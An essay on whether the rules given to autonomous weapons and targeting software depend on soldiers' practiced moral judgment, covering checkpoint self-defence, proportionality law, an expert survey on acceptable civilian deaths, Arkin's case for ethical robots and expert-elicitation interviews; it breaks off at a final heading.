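# Soldiers' moral judgment as the source of machine ethics in war

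## What a machine's rules for using force take from soldiers' judgment

Armed forces use machines that track targets, select them and in some cases fire on them. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) cites examples including the armed sentry robots on South Korea's border with the North and Iron Dome, Israel's defense against incoming munitions. Every such machine needs a specification, which is the set of written rules, numerical targets or training examples that determines how it behaves. The people who write the specification start from the law of war and commanders' orders. Both contain words like "excessive" and "imminent", and until recently a soldier or commander always decided how those words applied to a particular case.

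On one view, the ethics of military machines rests on practiced judgment. This is the ability to judge particular cases well, which people develop by deciding such cases repeatedly and learning from the results. If machines take over the decisions, people may lose the skill that the machines' rules came from. Critics reply that soldiers' judgment is a poor standard, that armies can record it well enough, or that armies can maintain it by other means.

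### A car at a checkpoint

A car drives toward a US Army checkpoint in Iraq and does not slow down. The soldiers have a drill called the "5 Ss". They shout or signal to the driver, shock him with something non-lethal such as a dazzling laser, and show their weapons. They then take a split second to look again before they shoot.

The drill applies the military's standing rules on self-defense. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a study by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic based on dozens of interviews with military personnel and other experts, describes what the 2005 version of those rules permits and requires. Unless the unit commander has directed otherwise, any soldier may fire in self-defense against a hostile act, which is an actual attack, or "hostile intent", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined as the threat of imminent use of force. He should try to calm the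 situation if time permits, though he has no duty to. He may use no more force than it takes to deal with the threat decisively.

None of this settles whether the driver is attacking. The 2005 rules say only that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. The soldier must judge from all the facts and circumstances known at the time, with no guidance on which facts count or how much.

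Soldiers told the clinic about drivers who kept coming because their brakes had failed, the radio drowned out the warning shots, they were rushing a pregnant woman to the hospital, or they were driving without their glasses. One officer estimated from memory that nine times out of ten the driver just wasn't paying attention. An Army lawyer described the opposite inference, that a driver who speeds on after a warning shot has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. Since the same behavior can fit either explanation, the drill produces evidence of intent only if the driver understood the signals, and the soldier has to judge whether he did.

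That judgment also depends on recent events. FindLaw describes a US company screening traffic near Karbala on March 31, 2003. Two days earlier, a suicide car bomber had killed four soldiers of the same division at a similar checkpoint, and commanders were briefing their troops to treat approaching vehicles as a potential threat. A car approaching fast was therefore stronger evidence of an attack on March 31 than on March 28, and no general definition of hostile intent could have included that change.

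Mistakes were common enough to show up in casualty figures. In Iraq, an average of one civilian a day was killed or injured at a military checkpoint between 2006 and 2007, according to Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*. In Afghanistan, the United Nations mission attributed at least 205 civilian deaths from 2008 through 2013 to incidents of this type, mostly at checkpoints and around convoys. That was 7 percent of the 2,931 civilian deaths it attributed to the Afghan government's side, including US forces.

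A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (2005) concluded that the self-defense rules are "judgment-based skills, not rules-based skills", and criticized reliance on printed cards. Training did not always teach that judgment. In the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait*, a veteran recalls that the Army drilled his unit well in how to fire but barely taught it when to, and that he got a folded pamphlet on the subject with no briefing.

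### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and how troops may use force. They stay within the law and are often stricter than it. In its Libya campaign, for example, NATO applied a policy of "zero expectation" of death or injury to civilians and stressed that the law did not require this.

*Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the law most fully. The United States has never ratified it, but much of what follows also binds states as customary law. Three of the treaty's rules matter most here.

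The principle of distinction requires warring parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military targets. Article 50 adds that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. Some doubt is nearly always present at a checkpoint, so a soldier who held his fire at the slightest uncertainty would hardly ever fire, while ignoring all but the gravest doubt would make the rule meaningless.

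The treaty's rule of proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The self-defense rules use a different test, in which "proportional" means no more force than the threat requires. Suppose the soldiers are certain that the driver is a bomber, and there is a bus full of people beside him. A burst of fire may be no more than they need to stop him, but they would still have to judge whether the expected harm to the people on the bus was excessive under the treaty.

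Article 57, on precautions in attack, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target and to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The protocol does not define "feasible", and what is feasible depends on the situation. A planner with a day to spare can send a drone to look again, while soldiers under fire in a street often cannot raise their heads to check for civilians.

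"Excessive" is the hardest of these words to define. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes a 2016 meeting at which some 20 military, academic and government experts tried to clarify it. By one participant's account, a Dutch law professor had proposed the word at the treaty conference, when states wanted an alternative to "proportionate", and they kept it without much discussion. No formula defines it, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Military manuals illustrate the rule with cases that nobody would dispute. An army may not bombard a village because of a single sniper, but it may strike an ammunition dump even though a farmer is plowing the field beside it. The experts also considered a less clear case, a strike expected to kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and around 15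 civilians, and the expert who raised it felt that it had no straight answer.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge whether the harm from an attack was disproportionate by asking what a reasonable person would have decided. The "reasonable military commander" standard comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal on the Yugoslav wars. The committee accepted that commanders with different doctrine, combat experience and national history might weigh a close case differently, but it expected many of them to agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the same tribunal's judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, given reasonable use of the information available. Both tests depend on what the commander could have known before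 the attack.

The judges referred to a person, while the committee referred to a commander. This difference matters for machines because a commander's standard would make military experience part of the legal test. Some experts at Gisel's meeting favored that standard because the decision-maker whose reasonableness is being judged has military training and experience. One expert wanted to drop the reference to a commander because it was imported from criminal law. Earlier, another critic outside the meeting had found the standard unsatisfactory unless lawyers defined the commander "in more civilian terms".

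The experts agreed more about how commanders learn to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. They observed that this is not at all intuitive at first and becomes more natural as officers work through scenarios and compare their answers with those of others. Armed forces also use software to estimate the likely civilian harm based on the munition, the place and the hour. Some forces use a matrix that grades advantage and harm as low, medium or high and rules out an attack that offers little advantage and causes great harm. Such a matrix is a small specification that a machine could follow, but it works only after an officer has decided what counts as "low" and "high". Many of the experts valued these tools as support for a commander's decision but rejected them as a replacement for it.

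### Knowledge that people cannot fully state

Officers may be unable to write down everything that goes into such decisions for engineers to copy, because some of it may be tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the work of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills like cycling. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi's explanation was that a person attends to the whole, such as staying upright or a friend's face, while relying on many details he does not attend to, and that he performs worse if he turns his attention to those details.

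Polanyi thinks recognition works the same way. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but the lists are useless to them until they learn to apply them at the bedside. He also mentions that the British police of his day had witnesses build a suspect's likeness by choosing eyes, lips and chins from a file of 550 facial features. The composite served only as one clue among others, although the same witness might pick the man out of a line at once. Polanyi later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

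Studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and trainers can use the results. He thought such studies leave out the knack of combining these acts, though he did not claim that skills are beyond analysis.

Practiced judgment in war probably combines knowledge that can be put into words with knowledge that can't. An Army lawyer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that troops on the ground might recognize a man digging at midnight as a farmer working on his irrigation ditch, while a helicopter crew might immediately think he was planting a bomb. The ground troops can explain that farmers there irrigate at night, but they may not be able to explain how they see that this particular man is digging like a farmer. The dispute about recording soldiers' judgment depends on how much of their knowledge is of this second kind, which nobody can tell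 in advance.

### Specifying, auditing and correcting

Suppose an army hands the checkpoint to a machine, either a gun with sensors or software that watches the camera feed and advises the soldier. People still have work to do at three points.

Someone has to decide how close and how fast a vehicle must be approaching before the machine gives its first warning, how long the driver has to react, and what counts as a reaction. If the machine learns from examples, someone has to label footage of each past approach as threatening or harmless. A few veterans can do this before the machine enters service, when they have time to argue.

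A machine that uses force has to be audited, which means checking its behavior against a standard that does not come from the machine. For hard cases, the obvious standard is the judgment of a person who decides the case without first seeing the machine's answer. The auditor then compares the two, but also needs to know what the decision was based on. In August 2010, a joint Afghan and coalition force fired on two Afghan civilians who had not responded to warnings as they approached a medical evacuation helicopter, killing one and wounding the other. The US military reported in a press release that the two had displayed hostile intent, but did not describe what they had done to display it. Nobody could check the judgment from that report, and a machine's log that recorded only "threat" would be just as inadequate.

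They also have to correct the specification when experience shows it is wrong. If a family is killed in their car, the deaths alone don't show which setting to change. The warning may have come too late, or the laser may have been invisible in daylight. The driver may also have done exactly what a bomber would have done, so that no acceptable rule could have saved him. Only someone who knows what approaching cars normally do can tell which of these happened.

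An army might be able to do one of these jobs but not another. For example, it could have an excellent specification written by an earlier generation of veterans but nobody left who can audit it.

### The argument in steps

The worry about automation joins these points into one argument. It has five steps, and each could turn out to be false.

1. The law leaves terms open. This is false if states can define "excessive", "feasible" and "imminent" so closely that a newcomer with the text in hand would decide as a veteran does. People have tried. *Setting the Standard*, a US Army paper on peacekeepers, proposes a short list of questions, the same for every mission, with deadly force authorized if the answer to each is yes. Other rules that the Joint Chiefs issued in 2005 tie an imminent threat to two conditions, the capability to kill or seriously injure and a demonstrated intent to do so. Such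 lists refute the step only if soldiers can answer the questions without the judgment that the lists were meant to replace.

2. Practiced judgment fills the open terms. It may be that fear, unit habit or a superior's temper fills them instead, or that experienced soldiers decide no better than new ones. Some of the experts at Gisel's meeting had put one hypothetical case to different militaries and received radically different answers. If that is typical, "soldiers' judgment" may not be a single thing that anyone could copy.

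3. Machine specifications borrow the result. Engineers might not need to borrow. A machine has no life of its own to defend, so its designers could forbid it to fire until the car's occupants do, and most of what soldiers know about reading hostile intent would drop out. (Somebody would still have to decide how much risk the soldiers standing behind the machine should bear.) Designers could also aim directly at fewer civilian deaths and ignore how soldiers decide. The step survives in a weaker form if courts go on measuring the machine's attacks against what a reasonable commander would have done.

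4. Automation removes the practice. This fails if soldiers keep making enough decisions of the same kind elsewhere, if exercises and simulations teach as well as the real thing, or if armies automate only tasks that people never did by hand. It also loses force if there was little practice to remove. Most armies spend most years at peace, and the veteran with the pamphlet had hardly practiced the decision before he faced it.

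5. So the ability to specify, audit and correct decays. Vallor calls the underlying loss moral deskilling, the fading of moral skill when the occasions for practicing it disappear. The step is false if the skill lasts without use, or if records of past decisions can stand in for living judges, which philosophers who follow Aristotle tend to deny. It is also false if counts of the dead and wounded are enough to show when a machine has gone wrong and how to put it right. The decay could be uneven, too: rules for a familiar kind of war might stay sound for decades while nobody remained who could write them for a new one.

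## How far experienced officers agree, and how well soldiers judge

Engineers can copy officers' judgment of proportionality into a machine only if the officers agree at least roughly. Gisel's experts had only an anecdote suggesting that they don't. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested for agreement among 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. A Hebrew report on the same experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), gives the scenarios and the casualty figures.

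### Two targets

Participants read about a war in which country B had invaded country A without justification to annex part of it. After two weeks of heavy losses, A has a chance to strike B's general headquarters, which would seriously hamper B's conduct of the war. In a second scenario, the target is a fairly small air base, and B has two others. Both targets lie beside a densely populated area, and the chance to attack will probably be gone the next day. Because many people confuse proportionality with necessity, the researchers also told participants that A had no way to gain the same advantage with less harm.

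Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was could then allow the attack only if no civilians would die, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say they had no reasoned answer.

No experiment can show that someone's limit on civilian deaths is morally correct, so the researchers looked for signs of reliability. They checked whether people in the same group gave similar numbers (convergence) and whether they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target (sensitivity). To test whether irrelevant details swayed the answers, they varied the order of the scenarios, described the attack as past or future, and told some participants that about 30 civilians would die, which might pull their answers toward 30.

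The table gives the median of the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| US citizens | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

These figures come from only 99 officers, plus 66 academics for the headquarters and 69 for the air base, because many participants did not name a number. The officers' answers for the headquarters varied widely, with a quarter willing to accept at most 30 deaths and another quarter willing to accept 200 or more.

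The researchers set a modest standard for agreement within a group, which was that the range of the middle half of its answers should be no wider than the median answer. They split the academics and the officers by nationality, and none of the four groups met the standard. The non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of range to median of 1.15 for the headquarters. The American officers were furthest from it, with a ratio of 5.43 for the same target. Israeli officers accepted fewer deaths than American officers and agreed more closely with each other, although both learn the same legal rule.

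About 62 percent of the officers had combat experience, and their answers did not differ materially from the others'. This is some evidence against the view that practice produces the judgment, but combat doesn't necessarily give officers practice in this particular decision. An infantry officer can spend a year under fire without ever approving an air strike near houses.

### Ranking is easier than pricing

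The officers did better on the other two tests. Like the academics, they accepted more deaths on average for the headquarters than for the air base. The US citizens showed no reliable difference between the two targets. Officers and academics also mostly avoided the two extreme answers, neither of which fits the law. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an earlier experiment with 331 legal experts, also found them sensitive to the considerations that the principle makes relevant.

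The researchers found no sign that irrelevant details swayed the officers, but reported that the suggested figure of 30 influenced academics and laypeople. The evidence for this advantage is weak, because none of those effects on the academics or laypeople reaches the usual 5 percent level of significance in the appendix's regression.

An officer could rank the two targets just by seeing which one mattered more, and the scenarios made that almost explicit. Naming a number also requires a way to convert the military value of a headquarters into human lives. In *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan described this to the Israel Democracy Institute as a coefficient for multiplying military value, and said that nobody could state what it should be.

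Experience may do little to give officers a standard for judging when harm is excessive. An officer who approves a strike may later find out how many people died, which improves his next estimate of the harm, but he does not find out whether that was too many. Officers can compare their answers with their colleagues', as Gisel's experts described, but this would draw them toward their own army's habits, which fits the gap between the Americans and the Israelis.

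Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor who replied to the Hebrew report, attributes the disagreement partly to a vague rule and partly to conflicting moral views, since some people object to any attack that kills civilians and others will accept any number of deaths if the advantage is great enough. He also thinks participants made different guesses about how much the attack would achieve. If so, some of the disagreement comes from the scenarios, which don't estimate how much sooner the war would end, as a real commander's staff would try to do.

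### What a designer could take from the answers

If a designer averaged the officers' answers, the machine would allow more deaths for the air base than for the headquarters, even though the air base was the less important target. A few enormous answers raised the mean to 11,448 deaths for the headquarters and 30,888 for the air base. The median avoids this problem, but it is 50 for both targets, so it doesn't reflect individual officers' sensitivity to a target's importance.

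The lower quartile, 30 deaths for the headquarters and 20 for the air base, keeps the targets in the right order. About three quarters of the officers who named a number would have accepted that many. It is a defensible limit for the machine, but the officers' answers give no reason to prefer it to the median. Choosing it requires a separate decision that the machine should be stricter than the typical officer.

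The order of the targets is safer to copy. The outer limits are too, because Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think experts can reliably recognize a clearly excessive attack. They add that most attacks fall between the extremes. A machine could refer those to an officer, but he would come from the same group that had failed to agree.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, warns that targeting software extends a trend toward turning complex legal and ethical judgments into numeric thresholds. A threshold of 50 would also hide how much the officers whose judgments it was based on had disagreed.

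The disagreement may trouble lawyers less than it troubles engineers. Bohrer writes in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels* that reasonable commanders will often weigh the same facts differently, and that the law is flexible by design, at the expense of consistency. The committee on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had also expected commanders to differ in close cases. An unusually permissive officer decides only the attacks that come to him, but an army that installs one setting in every machine applies it to all their attacks.

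The results led de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan to a more radical conclusion in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They seriously doubted that experts could offer practical guidance on such numbers, and proposed viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, the family of moral theories that starts from a person's character. On this view, two conscientious commanders might choose different numbers without either being at fault, and a callous commander could be at fault even with a number in the normal range.

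This gives the designer less to copy. A commander's conscientiousness might be visible in how he searched for alternatives or in his conduct over many decisions, but the answer "50" doesn't show whether he thought about it at all.

### Arkin's case against the human benchmark

Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who has designed software to keep armed robots within the law, objects more to soldiers' conduct than to their disagreements. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects a robot in battle to "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though not perfectly.

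Arkin's main reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while it is unsure of the target. Designers can also leave out fear and anger, and give it better sensors than a soldier has. He adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which he says may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots need not share this weakness. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might deter some violations.

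He takes his evidence about soldiers from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a US Army report on troops in Iraq and the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

According to Arkin's summary of the findings, about 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Just under 10 percent said their unit modified the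 rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

Hopes that soldiers will correct one another depend partly on their willingness to report abuse. Arkin reports that 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report that only 44 percent of soldiers in the same survey were willing to do so, compared with the 55 percent implied by Arkin's figure. The two accounts may have treated unanswered questions differently.

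In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, a military official played down the findings, saying that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them or mistreat anyone. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which some troops admitted mistreating people.

The 2007 survey found similar levels of misconduct, and an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for all soldiers under his command. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders showed their subordinates clips from war films, including *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and led a discussion of each. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers of one brigade, surveyed before the training, with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who said they had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for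 mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

Both sets of answers are self-reports, and soldiers who had just discussed the right answers with their superiors knew which answers were expected. The researchers also did not survey an untrained group at the same two times, so a change in the fighting could explain part of the improvement. Still, soldiers' conduct may depend a good deal on what their leaders tell them, and Arkin's figures describe an army that had not yet taught the subject systematically.

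Warner and colleagues also found that frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of self-reported unethical conduct. Post-traumatic stress did not predict it once they had accounted for combat. The link with combat counts against the idea that experience of war in itself makes people better judges.

### Shoot or don't shoot

The survey barely covers split-second decisions like the one at the checkpoint, but several experiments have tested them. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person*, researchers gave 24 participants non-lethal training ammunition and confronted them with role players before a close-combat course. All 24 shot the armed attacker. Six also shot an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two shot one who was passive, although the unarmed role players had instructions to obey any command.

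Mental fatigue makes such decisions worse. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers firing carbines on an Army range chose their targets less well after a mentally tiring task than after watching a 49-minute documentary about trains. A machine would not have that problem, so the finding supports Arkin.

Training can improve decisions about whether to shoot, depending on what it teaches. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, an experiment with police cadets and live ammunition, traditional firearms training made cadets faster and more accurate at hitting a geometric shape. Cadets who had instead learned where to look and what to attend to made better decisions in video scenarios. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* tested a cheaper method, an online task in which people searched groups of five photographs for someone holding a weapon. It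 found only limited evidence that the practice carried over to other tasks.

Some of the differences between people may not come from practice. In *Examining cognition in action*, laboratory tests of attention predicted performance on combat-relevant tasks, including a drill in which an armed or unarmed figure appeared for one second.

These experiments compare kinds of training or states of mind, not veterans with recruits, so they can't show whether soldiers get better at the decision over years of making it. Each trial also has a correct answer, because the figure either holds a weapon or doesn't. The driver at the checkpoint shows no weapon, and the soldier has to work out why he isn't stopping. A machine that recognized rifles perfectly would do well in the drill, but it couldn't use that skill to decide what to do about the car.

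### Bad conduct and good judges

A defender of practiced judgment can accept all of Arkin's figures, because nobody proposes to copy the average soldier. An officer may judge difficult attacks well while serving in an army where one soldier in ten mistreats civilians. Most of the misconduct in the survey also involved no difficult judgment. The rule against kicking a civilian for no reason, for example, is easy to write down.

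Arkin may therefore be right that a machine could follow a clear rule more reliably than frightened or angry people. That reliability helps less with proportionality, because the laws of war his robot is meant to obey use the word "excessive", which is not clear. Arkin himself lists turning the laws into something a machine can use among the "daunting problems" still to solve, along with telling combatants from noncombatants.

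Choosing better judges does not remove the difficulty either. The officers who answered Statman and colleagues had served for 17 years on average, and they disagreed widely. A designer who wanted to use only the best of them would need some way to identify them. If he picked those whose numbers he found reasonable, he would be applying his own standard.

Amichai Cohen, another Israeli law professor who replied to the Hebrew report, would stop looking for the right number. He thinks the proportionality rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to take care. Before an attack they must collect the information a reasonable commander would, plan to keep the harm to a minimum, and warn civilians unless a warning would compromise the operation. The decision belongs to whoever knows most about the likely effect on civilians. After any civilian casualties, the army must investigate independently.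 Cohen observes that no court had yet convicted anyone for the number of deaths alone. In the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take all the precautions.

Such duties are easier to build into a machine and to audit. An auditor can check a log to see whether the machine looked again or gave a warning, without having to decide whether 50 deaths were too many. But after careful preparation, an attacker may still expect 50 deaths and have to decide whether to go ahead. The word "reasonable" also requires judgment, since someone must say when the attacker knows enough.

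The experiment also did not test whether experts agree more about procedure than about numbers. In an essay of practical proposals that follows the Hebrew report, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan put much of their hope in the duty to cause no more harm than an attack requires, but they say researchers still need to check whether armies apply it properly.

### Who counts as an expert

The researchers counted academics as experts if they had published on the law or ethics of war. Nearly half of the academics sampled were American, and fewer than a quarter were women. About 70 percent considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry. The officers counted as experts because they served in one of two armies that had fought in recent decades.

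These choices affect the answers. American and Israeli officers gave different numbers, so the machine would depend on which army its designer consulted. Officers and US citizens also differed over whether to attack at all. About 26 percent of the US citizens did not accept that the headquarters was a legitimate target, compared with fewer than 3 percent of the officers. A panel of officers would rarely hear that objection, though the law probably supports the officers on this point.

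Armies normally choose their own experts, and they have an interest in what those experts conclude. In December 2023 a journalist asked an Israeli military spokesman about Israel's assessment that its forces had killed two Palestinian civilians for every Hamas fighter, and the spokesman called the ratio "tremendously positive". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) interprets the remark as a sign that Israel considered the ratio proportionate, but allows that he may have meant the war as a whole and not single attacks.

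Kremnitzer wants experienced commanders to work through mock trials with prosecutors, public defenders and judges, since real cases are too rare to clarify the rule. He also suggests asking how many deaths among our own civilians we would accept if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage. This question would correct some of the bias toward one's own side, but the attackers would still have to imagine the position of the people who live near the target, because the group includes none of them.

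The case for giving those people a say is that they are the ones who may die. But most of them would probably answer "none", which would forbid attacks that the law allows. In the scenario, country A's civilians also have something to lose if the invasion succeeds. And an army can hardly poll the enemy's population before a strike.

But civilians also know things that soldiers need to know, and an army can ask them without giving anyone a veto. An Iraqi driver could have told the designers of a checkpoint whether he could see the laser in daylight, or what he thought a warning shot meant, while veterans labeling footage of approaching cars would have to guess.

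## Interviewing experts to bring out unspoken knowledge

Once an army has chosen whose judgment to copy, its engineers have to find out how those people decide. Asking them for their rules usually gets a poor answer. A veteran of many checkpoints will probably recite the drill from his training, or say he could just tell that a driver was harmless.

Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of if-then rules from specialists. MYCIN, for example, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Getting the rules out of specialists was often harder than writing the software to apply them. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, called this difficulty a bottleneck, and it became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Specialists often noticed that they had left something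 out only when the program got a case wrong. Expert systems still did well in some narrow fields, so experts can express much of what they know as rules if someone helps them.

*Adaptive flexibility* (Boulton and Cole, 2016), a study of British armed police, describes the American psychologist Gary Klein's explanation of why experts find it difficult to give reasons for their decisions. An experienced person notices a few telling features of a situation, which remind him of earlier cases and of what worked in them. If the match is good, he acts without comparing alternatives. Afterwards he has no list of reasons to report because he never went through one.

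The wording of the question also matters. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) mentions some child protection caseworkers who tried to follow the guidelines when considering which action to take. The highly skilled caseworkers differed much more from the ordinary ones when considering which warning signs to watch. An engineer who asks a sergeant "What would you do?" may therefore get an answer that follows the manual.

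### The critical decision method

Elicitation is the general name for structured methods of getting experts to reveal how they decide. One of the most widely used is the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed from an older technique for studying incidents. The interviewer asks about one difficult case that the expert lived through, and goes over it several times. Phillips, McDermott and colleagues (1998), in *Cognitive Requirements for Small Unit Leaders in Military Operations in Urban Terrain*, describe a version that takes about two hours:

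1. The expert chooses an incident that challenged him and tells it from beginning to end, without interruption.
2. The interviewer goes back over the story and builds a timeline, which the expert checks.
3. On the timeline they mark the decision points, where the expert chose a course or could have chosen another.
4. The interviewer probes each decision point. He asks what the expert saw and heard, what he took it to mean, what he was trying to achieve and what else he considered. One of the probes is "What cues did you notice that a less-experienced leader would not?"
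5. The interviewer asks "what if" questions. Would the expert have decided differently if some detail had changed, and what mistake would a novice have made?

The interviewers then combine several experts' answers in a table that lists each decision, why it is hard, the relevant cues and the strategies experts use.

Boulton and Cole cite an earlier finding that methods of this kind bring out up to 43 percent more information relevant to decisions than ordinary interviews. They also warn that because these methods are still interviews, they probably miss some of the expert's intuition for the same reason ordinary interviews do.

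### One checkpoint incident, worked through

Suppose a sergeant is interviewed about an incident at a checkpoint he commanded. His first account is short. A white sedan approached the checkpoint fast and ignored the signals. The gunner wanted to shoot, but the sergeant told him to wait. The car stopped, and the driver was an old man on his way home.

The interviewer draws a timeline. The car comes around a bend 300 meters away at about 60 kilometers an hour. Six seconds later it passes the warning sign at 200 meters without slowing, and a soldier waves a flag. At 150 meters another soldier shines the laser at the windshield, with no effect. At 100 meters the gunner asks to fire and the sergeant says no. The driver brakes hard and stops 60 meters away, about 16 seconds after he came into view.

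The interviewer asks the sergeant why he said no, and he answers that it didn't feel like an attack. The interviewer then asks what he was looking at. He remembers that the sun was low behind the checkpoint and in the driver's eyes, so the driver probably couldn't see a flag or a laser. The car also held a steady speed. After some thought, he adds that the men at the roadside tea stall had stayed in their seats. People on that street usually heard about trouble before the soldiers did, and on bad days the stall emptied.

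The interviewer uses "what if" questions to find the limits of these cues. If the sun had been behind the driver, the sergeant would have assumed the driver saw the laser, and would have ordered a warning shot at 100 meters. An empty stall would have alarmed him, except during Friday prayers, when it was always empty. If the car had still been moving at 50 meters, he would have let the gunner fire at the engine. The interviewer then asks about a bomber who drives steadily into the sun and whom nobody at the stall knows about. The sergeant admits that he would have waited for the bomber too, and that a large bomb at 50 meters could have killed his soldiers.

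| Decision | Cues | The sergeant's rule | What a programmer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the warnings? | Car passes the sign without slowing | Signal to any car that does this | All of it, since sensors can measure distance and speed |
| Has the driver seen them? | Low sun in his eyes; no reaction to the laser | Don't count a missing reaction against a driver who faces the sun | Nearly all of it, since time and place give the sun's position |
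| Is it an attack? | Steady speed; men still at the tea stall | Worry when people who know the street leave | The speed; the stall only with a record of normal days and a list of exceptions |
| Let the gunner fire? | Distance | Fire at the engine if the car is still moving at 50 meters | The number, if a commander accepts the risk behind it |

The rule about the sun is a useful addition. It was missing from both the drill and the sergeant's first account, and a programmer could add it in an afternoon. It also suggests a remedy other than shooting, such as warning drivers with a loud horn in the evening.

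The tea stall is harder to use. A camera could count the men, but the count means something only to a person who knows that street, and the rule would be useless at the next checkpoint. The sergeant mentioned Friday prayers because the interviewer happened to ask about an empty stall. Nobody knows how many other exceptions he would recognize on duty but did not think of in the interview.

The 50-meter line is the item that most needs review, even though it looks the easiest to program. The sergeant never had to apply it, so it is a guess about what he would have done. It also sets how much danger his soldiers should accept to spare a driver who may be innocent, and another sergeant might have said 80 meters. The interview makes that choice explicit but does not show that it was a good one.

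### Armed police in Britain

Boulton and Cole used the method to compare experienced and inexperienced firearms officers. Most British police officers carry no gun, and armed officers go only to incidents where they expect a threat to life. The researchers interviewed 23 armed officers from Merseyside Police. Twelve were specialists with a median of 17 years as firearms officers, and 11 were novices with a median of 21 months. Each described a difficult armed confrontation they had been involved in.

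The specialists differed from the novices mainly in what the researchers call "adaptive flexibility". All 12 specialists described changing their role, position or tactics as the situation changed, compared with four of the novices. In one incident, guidelines called for surrounding a house and waiting for more officers, but the specialists went in as a pair because an injured victim was reported inside. A novice, by contrast, followed the procedure on keeping a baton gun within reach, and later decided that speed and freedom of movement would have been more useful.

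Novices could often see that a procedure wasn't working, but they were less sure what to do instead, and five of them checked with a more experienced colleague before acting. This result is awkward for designers because a machine with a fixed specification resembles the novice. Interviews can supply more rules, but the specialists stood out by knowing when to depart from the rules. A designer could at least have the machine do what those five novices did and refer a case to a person when its procedure no longer fits events.

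In the interviews, the specialists could explain less about the shot itself than about how they approached the scene and kept control of it, which is also where an officer can do most to avoid having to shoot. They reported a tipping point at which they believed they were about to die, and after that they acted on instinct. One described it as "me or him". Their limited ability to explain these decisions may matter little for Arkin's robot, which would not need that instinct.

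The comparison has limits. The specialists had passed a selection course, completed 18 or 19 weeks of extra training, and trained again every six weeks, so years of practice are only one possible cause of the difference. The researchers also counted what officers mentioned. Eleven specialists but only one novice talked about gaining control of the incident, although the novices described using stealth to keep an advantage over the suspect. Nobody checked whether the specialists' decisions turned out better.

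### Soldiers who clear buildings

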